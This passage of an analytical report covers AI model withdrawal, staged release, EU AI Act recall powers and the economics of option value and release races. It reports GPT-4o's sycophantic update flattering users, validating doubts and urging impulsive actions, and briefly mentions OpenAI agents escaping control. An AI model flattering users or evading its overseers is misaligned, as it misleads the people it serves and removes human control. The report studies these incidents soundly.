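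Removing a single dangerous capability would avoid much of this disruption, but developers cannot yet do it reliably. Machine unlearning is meant to make a trained model lose particular knowledge or skills. Ziosi and colleagues report that it suppresses them in most situations, but determined users can bring them back with carefully written prompts or further training. A developer that reopens access after such a repair may therefore have prevented less harm than it believes. The same review found that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response, and it lists emergency rollback procedures among the proposed remedies. O'Brien and colleagues had asked for such preparations in 2023.

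### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's rollback of an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is well documented. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before release, the update scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. The company trusted the users' reaction over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

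OpenAI had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. The trial on a few users was in effect an early stage of release. Trying the update on more people would probably not have changed OpenAI's decision to release it, because the company was measuring whether they liked the model.

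OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April 2025, completed it on Friday, and watched early use and feedback over the weekend. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported widespread complaints from users that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly while it prepared a stronger correction. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. The whole episode lasted about five days.

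This release was easy to reverse because OpenAI hosted the model, had a working older version ready, and acted before users had spent long with the new one. Withdrawing the model could not undo decisions people had already made on its advice. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a rare harm could have affected many of them. Neither of the company's accounts includes an estimate of how many.

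Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It had not announced this update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to announce even small updates in future and explain their known limitations. These are sensible responses, but a sycophancy test will not catch other faults that nobody has thought to test for.

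Google made a narrower withdrawal in February 2024, when it stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people but left the rest of the product running. In O'Brien and colleagues' terms, this is a limit on capabilities. Gemini had produced historically inaccurate pictures, including racially diverse soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Users waited about six months for the feature to begin returning, whereas ChatGPT's users had a replacement almost at once. Google had launched the feature only three weeks before suspending it, so it had no well-tried older version to restore. The suspension also couldn't remove the pictures that people had already shared.

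### Who else can force a withdrawal

A cloud company can also stop running a model on its machines, whether or not the developer agrees. O'Brien and colleagues want cloud companies to check the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing power, and to give the police a direct line for reporting misuse. A cloud company that withdraws a model on its own may achieve little, though. If Amazon stopped offering Claude Fable 5.2, customers could still get it from Google, Microsoft or Anthropic.

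Courts can order a company to stop offering an unlawful product. On 2 December 2026 the European Union began applying a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Individuals and organisations can enforce the ban directly in court, and companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A developer whose general image model broke the ban could probably comply by removing the banned capability while keeping the rest of the model available.

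Governments can also intervene directly, as the US government did before Anthropic suspended Fable 5. The AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to request that a developer restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). In the Act's definitions for AI systems, withdrawal stops further supply. Recall also covers systems that customers already have, but no legal order could collect every downloaded copy of an open-weights model.

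The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models, only after it has evaluated the model under Article 92 and found serious and substantiated grounds for concern. Article 93 does not attach this requirement to withdrawal or recall, although these are severe measures. In practice the Commission would probably want comparable evidence, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes withdrawal and recall as the most extreme case. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter, so the threat of withdrawal may be useful even if the Commission never carries it out.

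The powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Later that month, the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned the safety and security of models and how developers monitor them after release. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

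On 11 September, after incidents in which OpenAI's agents had escaped control, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to raise this possibility publicly in connection with specific incidents. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of the Commission using Article 93 to do so.

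A developer would have good reason to comply, because fines for breaches such as inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The Commission may have more trouble gathering the evidence. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that its evaluation unit had only 36 staff. A withdrawal under the Act would also apply only to the EU market. It could protect Europeans from a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, but an attacker outside the EU could still use the same model against a European hospital.

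## The option value of waiting, staging and pulling back

Economists studied irreversible decisions under uncertainty decades before anyone had to decide whether to release an AI model, with early examples involving land, roads and factories. The same reasoning applies to a model release, except that a developer can often reverse part of one.

### Why a good project may be worth postponing

Suppose a government must decide whether to allow mining in a valley where a rare plant grows. Mining would bring the country $10 million this year. In later years it would bring another $50 million if the plant has no medical use, but if the plant contains a valuable drug, destroying it would leave the country $40 million worse off in those years. Each outcome has a probability of 0.5, so mining now is worth 10 + 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 40 = $15 million on average.

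If botanists will finish studying the plant by next year, the government can do better than 15 by waiting for their results and opening the mine only if the plant is useless. It gives up this year's 10 but gets an even chance of gaining 50 with no chance of losing 40, for an expected value of 25. A positive expected value is therefore not enough reason to act now when the act is irreversible and more information is coming.

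Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the term quasi-option value for what the prospect of learning adds to the value of waiting. Without the botanists, waiting would be worth only 5, because the government would face the same gamble next year. With them it is worth 25, so the quasi-option value is 20. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Neither result requires the decision-maker to dislike risk. The government in the botanist example considers only the average outcome and still does better by waiting.

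Quasi-option value is never negative, but it can be too small to justify waiting. If mining brought 30 this year instead of 10, the botanists' results would still add 20 to the value of waiting, but mining now would be worth 35 and waiting only 25. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, correct an economist who had confused quasi-option value with the overall advantage of waiting. They also explain that it is a correction for people who plan as if they will never learn more, so anyone who has already accounted for future learning when comparing plans would count it twice by adding it. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, says investors should go ahead only when delay costs more than the expected value of the information it would bring.

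Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) applies this reasoning to companies. A firm that builds a factory cannot get its money back if the price of its product falls, so it may do better to wait and see where the price goes. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that the firm's option to postpone has the same mathematical form as Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value. The option is valuable only because the firm will learn something it can still act on, so a developer that delays a model for three months without testing anything gains no option value.

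According to the OECD, quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. It adds that a project's benefits, as well as its costs, may be irreversible. This matters for AI because delay can also do permanent damage. If attackers destroy a clinic's records in March through a flaw that a withheld model would have found, releasing the model in April will not restore them.

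The original theory deals with all-or-nothing choices, whereas a staged release lets a developer choose how far to go. Hanemann (1989) warns in *Information and the concept of option value* that some conclusions change when partial development is possible. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails under some assumptions about how willing people are to shift consumption between periods. A developer should therefore calculate what a stage is worth rather than assume that a smaller first step is always better.

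### The option to abandon

Unlike the mining government, a developer that hosts its model can stop a project it has started. The abandonment option is the right to end a project later if it turns out badly. Its value is how much more a plan is worth with that right than without it.

If withdrawal were free and prevented all future harm, deciding when to release a model would be easy. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* argues that uncertainty has no effect on the timing of a fully reversible investment, because the investor only needs to compare today's revenue with today's costs. Most releases lie between this case and the mine. For instance, *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) distinguishes cheap, reversible patches to AI products from more expensive changes that are harder to reverse.

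### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A developer has finished a model that it expects to sell for two periods. The model has a 0.2 probability of being harmful. When everyone uses it, the model earns B = 100 each period and, if harmful, also does H = 600 of harm each period. For simplicity, the developer counts all the harm as its own, withdrawal prevents all later harm, and money is worth the same in both periods. Withdrawing the model from everyone costs K on top of the lost profit, and withdrawing it from a tenth of users costs a tenth of K.

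| Plan | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to all, never withdraw | 100 − 0.2 × 600 = −20 | −20 | −40 |
| Test in-house, then release if the test finds nothing | 0 | 0.94 × 100 − 0.14 × 600 = 10 | 10 |
| Release to 10% of users, then to all if the trial finds nothing | 0.1 × (−20) = −2 | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 − 0.1 × 0.1K = 30 − 0.01K | 28 − 0.01K |
| Release to all, withdraw if harmful | −20 | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2K = 80 − 0.2K | 60 − 0.2K |

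The in-house test catches 30% of harmful models. The probability that the model is harmful and the test misses it is therefore 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Adding the 0.8 probability that the model is safe gives a 0.94 probability of release.

The trial on 10% of users catches half of harmful models. There is a 0.1 probability that the developer discovers the harm and withdraws the model from the trial users, and a 0.9 probability that it releases the model to everyone. The 0.9 includes a 0.1 probability that the model is harmful and the trial missed it.

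Full release reveals the truth after one period. The developer then keeps a safe model on the market and withdraws a harmful one.

If the developer loses nothing by withdrawing a harmful model, the abandonment option turns a loss of 40 into a gain of 60. If withdrawal loses the developer K, the option is worth 100 − 0.2K. This falls to zero when K reaches 500, because leaving a harmful model up also loses 500 (600 of harm minus 100 of earnings).

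Full release is the best plan when the withdrawal cost K is low, and the trial is better when K is high. The two plans have equal value when 60 − 0.2K = 28 − 0.01K, which gives K = 32 / 0.19, or about 168. Full release has a 0.2 probability of incurring all of K, whereas the trial has a 0.1 probability of incurring a tenth of it. A developer with few dependent customers may therefore have good reason to release widely and monitor the model closely, while one whose customers would suffer badly from a shutdown should start with the trial.

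The case for the trial is also stronger when a release is harder to reverse. Suppose withdrawal prevents only half of the second period's harm, because attackers have kept what they got from the model. The value of full release then falls by another 0.2 × 300 = 60, to −0.2K. The value of the trial falls by only another 0.1 × 0.1 × 300 = 3, to 25 − 0.01K, because few people had the model. The trial is now the better plan even if withdrawal is free (K = 0).

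The example also reproduces Arrow and Fisher's result if a harmful model does 450 of harm a period instead of 600. Releasing to everyone permanently then has an expected value of 2 × (100 − 0.2 × 450) = 20, but testing in-house first is worth 94 − 0.14 × 450 = 31, so the developer that can't withdraw should still wait.

### When to withdraw

The example assumes that the developer learns whether the model is harmful and bears all the harm. In practice, the developer must act on uncertain evidence, and other people bear much of the harm. Let π be the probability that the model is harmful, given the evidence so far, and let λ be the share of the harm that the developer counts as its own. Reversibility is again *r*.

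With one period of sales left, keeping the model up is worth B − πλH to the developer. Withdrawing it is worth −K − πλ(1 − r)H, because the developer pays K and some of the harm happens anyway. Withdrawal is the better choice when

K < πλrH − B

The right-hand side is the harm that the developer would expect to avoid, minus the profit it would give up. With B = 100 and H = 600, the highest withdrawal cost the developer should accept is:

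| Case | π | λ | r | Withdraw if K is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, bears all harm, fully reversible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 500 |
| Withdrawal prevents half the harm | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 200 |
| Evidence is only even | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| Developer bears a quarter of the harm | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 50 |

Halving the reversibility has the same effect as halving the probability, because the formula multiplies them. A developer that can prevent only half the harm therefore needs stronger evidence before a shutdown is worthwhile.

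The share of harm that the developer bears, λ, can matter even more. If λ is 0.25, a developer that knows its model is harmful, and could stop all the harm by withdrawing it, will still leave it up if withdrawal costs more than 50. If the developer bore all the harm, that threshold would be 500. If λ is 0.25 and *r* is 0.5, the threshold is 0.25 × 0.5 × 600 − 100 = −25, so the developer would keep selling the harmful model even if withdrawing it were free.

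O'Brien and colleagues' advice to act early with mild measures follows from the same rule. If K is 100 and the developer bears all the harm, a full shutdown that prevents all of it is worthwhile only when the probability that the model is harmful exceeds (100 + 100) / 600, or one in three. If a filter would prevent half the harm at a total cost of 15 in lost sales and annoyed customers, the developer should switch it on once the probability exceeds 15 / 300, or one in twenty.

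### Why a suspension can pay when a permanent withdrawal does not

With the original numbers, two periods of sales ahead and a 0.2 probability of harm, leaving the model up for both periods is worth −40. If permanent withdrawal costs 150, it is worth −150, which is worse than leaving the model up.

Suppose the developer instead suspends the model for one period while its engineers find out whether it is harmful. If they clear the model, it returns for the second period, and the developer loses only 10 from the interruption because most customers wait. If they find it harmful, the developer withdraws it permanently and loses the full 150. This plan is worth 0.8 × (100 − 10) − 0.2 × 150 = 42.

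Most of the improvement comes from what the engineers learn. If they could investigate equally well with the model running, leaving it up while they did so would be worth −20 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 150 = 30. The investigation raises the value from −40 to 30, and taking the model offline adds the remaining 12.

When the probability of harm is below one in six, the model's expected earnings exceed its expected harm. Suspension then makes sense only if the engineers need the model offline or can finish much sooner without customers on it. The cost of a suspension also has to stay low. If it lasts so long that it costs as much as a permanent withdrawal, the plan is worth 0.8 × (100 − 150) − 0.2 × 150 = −70, and the developer would have done better to leave the model up.

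### Slow adoption while the evidence comes in

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply option reasoning to the spread of AI through a whole economy. In their model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster occurs, sectors using the new technology suffer damage, and some cannot switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to remove chatbots after learning that they harm students.

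Nobody knows at the start whether there will be a disaster, but one becomes less likely the longer the economy goes without it. In one numerical example, the initial probability is 20%, and a disaster that is going to happen takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the probability that it will ever happen has fallen to about 8%.

A sector should adopt the new technology once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is at that moment, how likely the sector is to be unable to switch back, and how much it would lose if it couldn't. Sectors with less potential for damage should adopt it first. Adoption is therefore gradual, usually starting slowly and speeding up once people are fairly sure no disaster is coming.

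Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption can be very slow even when the new technology is only modestly better. They assume that half of the affected sectors cannot switch back, and that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

A more promising technology should spread more slowly, but only where the damage from a disaster would exceed the value of what the technology produces. One reason is that a more capable technology is assumed to do more damage when people misuse it. The other is that fast growth puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay loses little of their value. In sectors with less at stake, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

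In this model, private companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage, as a developer does when λ is below 1. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-made disinformation could be profitable for a social media company even if it is disastrous for democracy. One remedy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough. A developer could similarly allow its model to tutor students before allowing it to control a power station.

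A developer cannot use these figures to decide how many weeks to wait. They describe a whole society choosing over decades, and they depend on a disaster probability that Acemoglu and Lensman set at twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. Acemoglu and Lensman also treat an uncertain loss as no worse than a certain loss of the same average size. Most importantly, they assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they leave the value of early experiments to future work.

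### When only use reveals the harm

The advice can reverse if people have to use AI to discover its harms. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of possible users who have adopted the technology. If 40% have adopted a harmful technology, there is a 40% chance of discovering the harm within the period. Adoption then produces useful information in addition to its direct benefit.

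If society can reverse adoption, the best choice in this model is to adopt either fully or not at all. Full adoption can be right even if we expect it to do more harm than good at first. In the worked example, releasing the AI model to everyone loses 20 on average in the first period, but the whole plan is worth 60 if withdrawal is free. With those numbers, full release is better than no release as long as the probability of harm is below about 29%.

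Gans compares first-period adoption with what it would be if nobody could learn anything. In the table below, optimists are people who would adopt the technology on present evidence, and pessimists are people who would not.

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
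| By studying it without wide use | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists do not change |

Laboratory study works well when its subject behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as many physical products do. Gans argues that it works less well when people change their behaviour in response to AI. Researchers might find that chatbots make students harder to assess and so discourage them from working, but miss new ways of learning that take several years to develop. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but change how people behave once everyone uses it. His argument is theoretical, and he offers no data on how often this happens. OpenAI's GPT-4o update partly fits his argument because the model's flattery became obvious within days of full release, although a small trial had not prevented it.

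Fisher and Hanemann had discussed the same reversal forty years earlier. A company may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is oil under the seabed, so the case for some drilling is strong. But biologists can study a valley's plants without anyone digging up the valley. Fisher and Hanemann thought environmental questions were more often like the second case. They proposed asking, for any project, whether development is the only way to learn and how much of it is needed.

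Whether a developer can assess a danger without releasing its AI model depends on the danger. Testing on isolated machines can show whether the model writes working attack software, but not how a million lonely people will respond to a chatbot over a year.

Whether staging is worthwhile depends on the answer to their question about how much development is needed. In the worked example, a tenth of users reveal half of harmful models. If they revealed only a tenth, as Gans's assumption implies, a trial that found nothing would lower the probability of harm from 20% to 18%. Releasing to everyone would still lose money on average, so the trial would have achieved nothing. Staged release depends on early users revealing a share of harmful models far larger than their share of all users, which is a reason to choose early users who will test the model hard.

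Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, which summarizes Gans's work for a wider audience, concludes that a pause makes sense only if people use it to learn about harms. Instead of a pause, Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends more small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. That advice suits technologies that are hard to reverse. In Gans's model, partial adoption is never the best choice when society can reverse it freely.

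### A speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that can learn either by expanding its technology or by keeping it at the same scale and letting time pass. Expansion is risky because the company cannot reverse it, while waiting delays the benefits. Some side effects appear only after enough time has passed, however many people use the technology.

In this model, a regulator oversees a company that gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure. The company may also know more than the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may expand by each date and changes as evidence comes in. The regulator sets each cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself, given what it knows. The company can expand more slowly without penalty.

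They prove that no other scheme of taxes and limits guarantees a better worst-case result, whatever the company privately learns and however eager it is to expand. The intuition is that a company more eager than society will stop short of the cap only if it sees a good reason for caution, and society would then want it to be cautious too. They also show that, if the number of possible scales is finite, this is the only policy that both offers this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later.

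This supports limiting both the size of each release stage and how soon the next one may begin. If an AI model harms people only after six months of use, admitting ten times as many users for one month will not reveal the harm. In an extension of the theoretical model, waiting also gives people a chance to develop remedies that make the technology safe, which may be harder once it is in wide use.

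The assumption that expansion is irreversible fits open weights better than hosted models, because a developer can cut back access to a hosted model. The proof also requires the company and the regulator to start with the same estimate of the danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limits should be or who should decide, the questions on which developers and their critics disagree most.

### What a quiet trial can show

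A small trial has option value only if its result could change the developer's decision. In the worked example, releasing the model to everyone is worthwhile when the probability of harm is below 100 / 600, or about 17%. A trial that catches half of harmful models lowers the probability from 20% to 11% if it finds nothing, so the developer can reasonably release the model to everyone. If the trial catches only 5% of harmful models, finding nothing lowers the probability to 19%, and the developer should still not release it to everyone.

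A trial can easily miss rare faults, since a small group of users will probably not encounter them. Delayed harms are even harder to detect, because a short trial may have no chance of catching them. A malicious tester who finds a way around the safeguards may also keep it secret until the full release.

False alarms also reduce the value of testing, but the example assumes that no safe model fails a test. If the in-house test wrongly rejected one safe model in ten, the developer would lose 0.08 × 100 = 8 on average, and the plan would be worth 2 instead of 10. The same error rate would reduce the value of the trial by 8, plus any loss from withdrawing a safe model from its early users.

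### Probabilities that nobody knows

All these calculations assume a probability that the model is harmful, and the best plan depends heavily on it. If the probability is 5% instead of 20%, releasing to everyone is worth at least 140 and the trial about 90, so the developer should release widely whatever withdrawal costs. At 30%, all four plans in the example lose money, so the developer should withhold the model. Competent experts could easily disagree by this much, especially about the dangers for which Ziosi and colleagues found no relevant historical record.

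A developer can still use the calculation to find the probability of harm at which its decision would change, then judge whether the evidence puts the model clearly above or below that threshold. This helps when the model's risk is far from the threshold. Near the threshold, a developer that wants to release can always find a defensible estimate that supports doing so.

Another response is to give more weight to the worst outcomes. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) cites work by the economists Martin Weitzman and Christian Gollier to support strong precaution under deep uncertainty about catastrophe. This approach protects against overconfidence, but it can also justify withholding almost anything, since someone can imagine a terrible use for most capable models. Koh and Sanguanmoo's guarantee does not solve the problem either, because it covers uncertainty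 about what the company knows and wants, while the regulator still needs an initial estimate of the danger.

### Losses without a limit

Tan points out that in the usual theory of investment options, an investor whose project fails loses at most the money it put in. A firm that builds a useless factory, for example, loses the cost of the factory. An AI developer could cause harm far greater than its investment, and most of that harm could fall on other people.

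A very small probability of such harm can outweigh everything else in the calculation. If the worked example also included a 1 in 10,000 chance that full release immediately causes a catastrophe with harm of 1,000,000, the expected loss from that catastrophe would be 100, and the best case for full release would fall from 60 to −40. The right to withdraw does not reduce this loss, because the catastrophe is over before the developer learns that the model can cause it.

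This limits Gans's case for learning by use. He deals mainly with harms that have precedents, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, whose early damage society can observe and respond to. If the first sign of danger could be the catastrophe itself, the developer has to learn from isolated tests, even if those tests are slower and miss other things. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise find that any chance of very large, irreversible damage justifies a longer delay, even when the expected damage is small.

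A company's own incentive to be cautious may be weakest in these cases. A company with $50 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so if its model did $5 trillion of harm, it would bear at most 1% of it. Its λ for that catastrophe would be 0.01 unless its managers cared about the rest of the harm for other reasons. Tan argues that competition can push developers to release a model even when they would all suffer from the catastrophe themselves.

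## How rival developers change the decision

The government in the mining example could wait a year for the botanists because nobody else could mine the valley. Suppose a neighbouring country can tunnel to the same ore from its side of the border without harming the plant. Mining now is still worth $15 million. Waiting is worth $25 million if the ore is still there next year and nothing if the neighbour has taken it, so a 40% chance of losing the ore reduces the expected value of waiting to $15 million. If the chance is higher, the government should mine now, even though it has learned nothing more about the plant.

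Economists use the term "preemption" for acting earlier than one otherwise would so that a rival does not act first. Rivalry doesn't always lead to preemption. Tan describes work by Helen Weeds (2002) in which two firms in a research race both hold back when the technology is risky enough. Whether a developer should rush depends on how much it could lose to a rival by waiting.

### A game between two developers

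In the two-period example, K is the loss from withdrawing the model from everyone. A trial on a tenth of users is worth 28 − 0.01K, and full release with withdrawal if the model proves harmful is worth 60 − 0.2K. If K is 300, the trial is worth 25 and full release is worth 0, so a developer without rivals should stage the release.

Now suppose two developers finish such models at the same time. If one releases fully while the other stages, it takes an amount of profit *g*, the first-mover gain, from the other. Some of this may come from customers who abandon the slower developer's older products, so its loss can exceed what the new model would have earned. With g = 40, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first in each cell:

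| | B stages | B releases fully |
|---|---|---|
| **A stages** | 25, 25 | −15, 40 |
| **A releases fully** | 40, −15 | 0, 0 |

If B stages, A gets 25 by staging and 40 by releasing fully. If B releases fully, A gets −15 by staging and 0 by releasing fully. Full release is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore release fully and get 0, although each would get 25 if both staged.

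Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies such a game by the order of its payoffs. From best to worst for a player, the outcomes are defecting against a partner who cooperates (40 in the table), mutual cooperation (25), mutual defection (0) and cooperating with a partner who defects (−15).

Both developers abandon staging if and only if *g* exceeds 25. A developer that releases fully gives up staging's advantage of 25, but it gains *g* if its rival stages, or avoids losing *g* if its rival releases fully. At *g* = 20, each developer would stage whatever the other did.

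A higher withdrawal cost, K, increases the advantage of staged release over full release. That advantage is (28 − 0.01K) − (60 − 0.2K) = 0.19K − 32, as long as K is below 500. It is 25 when K is 300 and 44 when K is 400, so at 400 a first-mover gain of 40 would no longer be enough to make full release the better choice. Contract terms that lower the withdrawal cost, which O'Brien and colleagues recommend for good reasons, therefore also make full release more tempting.

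The table describes two conscientious developers, each of which counts all the harm its model does as its own. If a developer bore only a quarter of the harm, full release would be worth 140 to it and staged release about 82, even without a rival. Competition can explain why a developer that wants to stage a release does not, but some developers would choose full release without that pressure.

### Withdrawing a model while a rival keeps selling

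Rivals also affect how much harm withdrawal prevents. In the earlier example, a developer that knew its model was harmful and could stop all the harm should withdraw it if withdrawal cost less than 500. Suppose half of the withdrawn use moves to a rival's model that is just as harmful. For a developer that cares about total harm, reversibility, *r*, then falls from 1 to 0.5, and the highest withdrawal cost it should accept falls to 0.5 × 600 − 100 = 200.

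The threshold does not fall for a developer moved only by liability for its own model, because it is not liable for the harm its former users do with a rival's model. If the law makes it pay for all the harm its own model does, its threshold is still 500. In this respect, it has a firmer reason to withdraw than a public-spirited developer. In practice, liability rarely covers all of the harm, which lowers the threshold sharply.

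The threshold also depends on how harmful the rival's model is. If it does half as much harm per user as the withdrawn model, *r* is 0.75 and the threshold is 350. If it does twice as much, withdrawal prevents no harm. A developer cannot easily know where its users would go, and one that wants to keep selling can always assume they would switch to a more harmful model.

The decision changes if both developers discover that their models share the same fault. Suppose each cares about total harm, and withdrawing costs it 300 plus the profit from its model. If one withdraws while the other keeps selling, half of its users move to the other model, so withdrawing prevents 300 of harm. It costs 400, including 100 of lost profit, so neither developer will go first. Once one has withdrawn, however, the remaining model does 900 of harm and earns 150. Withdrawing that model would prevent 900 of harm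 and cost 450. Each developer should therefore withdraw if it expects the other to, and keep selling if it doesn't.

This is a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. It is much easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma because neither side gains by breaking an agreement to withdraw, so each only needs to believe that the other will keep it. Cobben and colleagues likewise associate the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt and races for greater capability with the prisoner's dilemma.

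### Models of a race to release

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early formal model of an AI race in *AI & Society*. In their model, competitors choose how much to invest in safety. As Tan summarises it, intense competition pushes them to sacrifice safety for speed, which the three researchers called a race to the precipice.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) studies when two competing firms choose to release their models. It is a preprint that has not passed peer review and is labelled "preliminary and incomplete". Both firms start work at the same time. Their models improve at a slowing rate, and better models do less harm. The firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market, 70% in the main numerical example, and neither firm takes harm to others into account.

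In that example, which has no particular unit of time, a firm without a rival would release at 2.40 and the best date for society is 2.64. With a rival, both firms release at 0.38. Most of the haste comes from competition, since a lone firm that ignored the harm entirely would still wait almost long enough. Qi then compares four policies with doing nothing:

| Policy | Release time | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
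| Compulsory delay between announcement and release | 0.38 | −1.144 |
| No policy | 0.38 | −0.587 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 0.109 |
| Credible voluntary commitments | 2.40 | 0.702 |
| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 0.705 |

A minimum standard works because it stops either firm from winning the race by releasing an unfinished model. The tax makes the firms account for the harm but doesn't remove the reward for releasing first. Voluntary commitments work almost as well as the standard if each firm can detect and punish the other's violations. If the commitments are not enforced, the firms ignore them and release at 0.38.

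Surprisingly, the paper claims that a compulsory delay makes matters worse. The regulator freezes the model during the waiting period, and the firms supposedly announce earlier to keep their place in the queue, so customers get a cruder model on the same date. This does not appear to follow from the paper's payoffs. A delay that applies to both firms shrinks the rewards for announcing first and second by the same proportion, so neither has a reason to announce earlier. Qi also says that delays can help if firms are allowed to keep improving their models while they wait, as they are during a staged release.

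The outcome in which both firms release at 0.38 has a similar problem. A firm that releases alongside its rival gets half the market with a crude model, worth about 0.15. If it waited until 2.40, it would get only 30% of the market but with a far better model, worth about 0.21. One firm should therefore release early and the other late. Welfare by the paper's measure would then be about 0.06 instead of −0.587, so competition does harm, but considerably less than the table suggests.

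Qi cites clustered releases as evidence, such as four frontier models that appeared in November 2025. Firms may release models at about the same time for other reasons, including similar computing schedules, and the corrected version of Qi's model predicts that releases would spread out. The assumption that better models are safer is also doubtful for frontier AI. GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at everything, including cyberattacks, and became safe enough to sell because OpenAI added safeguards.

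In one of the paper's extensions, a narrow first release lets the firm learn about the danger but gives up part of the advantage of being first, so stages become fewer and shorter as that advantage grows. The proof is only a sketch, but the two-by-two table has the same logic. In another extension, adding more firms also brings releases forward, because later firms have to split what the leader leaves them. Qi concludes that breaking up a concentrated industry could make it less safe. If the effect is large, this would conflict with the usual aims of competition policy.

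### When everyone shares the catastrophe

Tan asks what happens if a failure would ruin the winner and the loser alike. His working paper, in a draft of May 2026, concerns two powerful actors, such as states, racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all the mental work that people can. Safety research takes time. The probability that the system is safe after a time *t* is

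p = 1 − e^(−at)

where *a* measures how fast the research makes progress. If *a* is 0.1 a year, seven years of research give roughly an even chance of a safe system.

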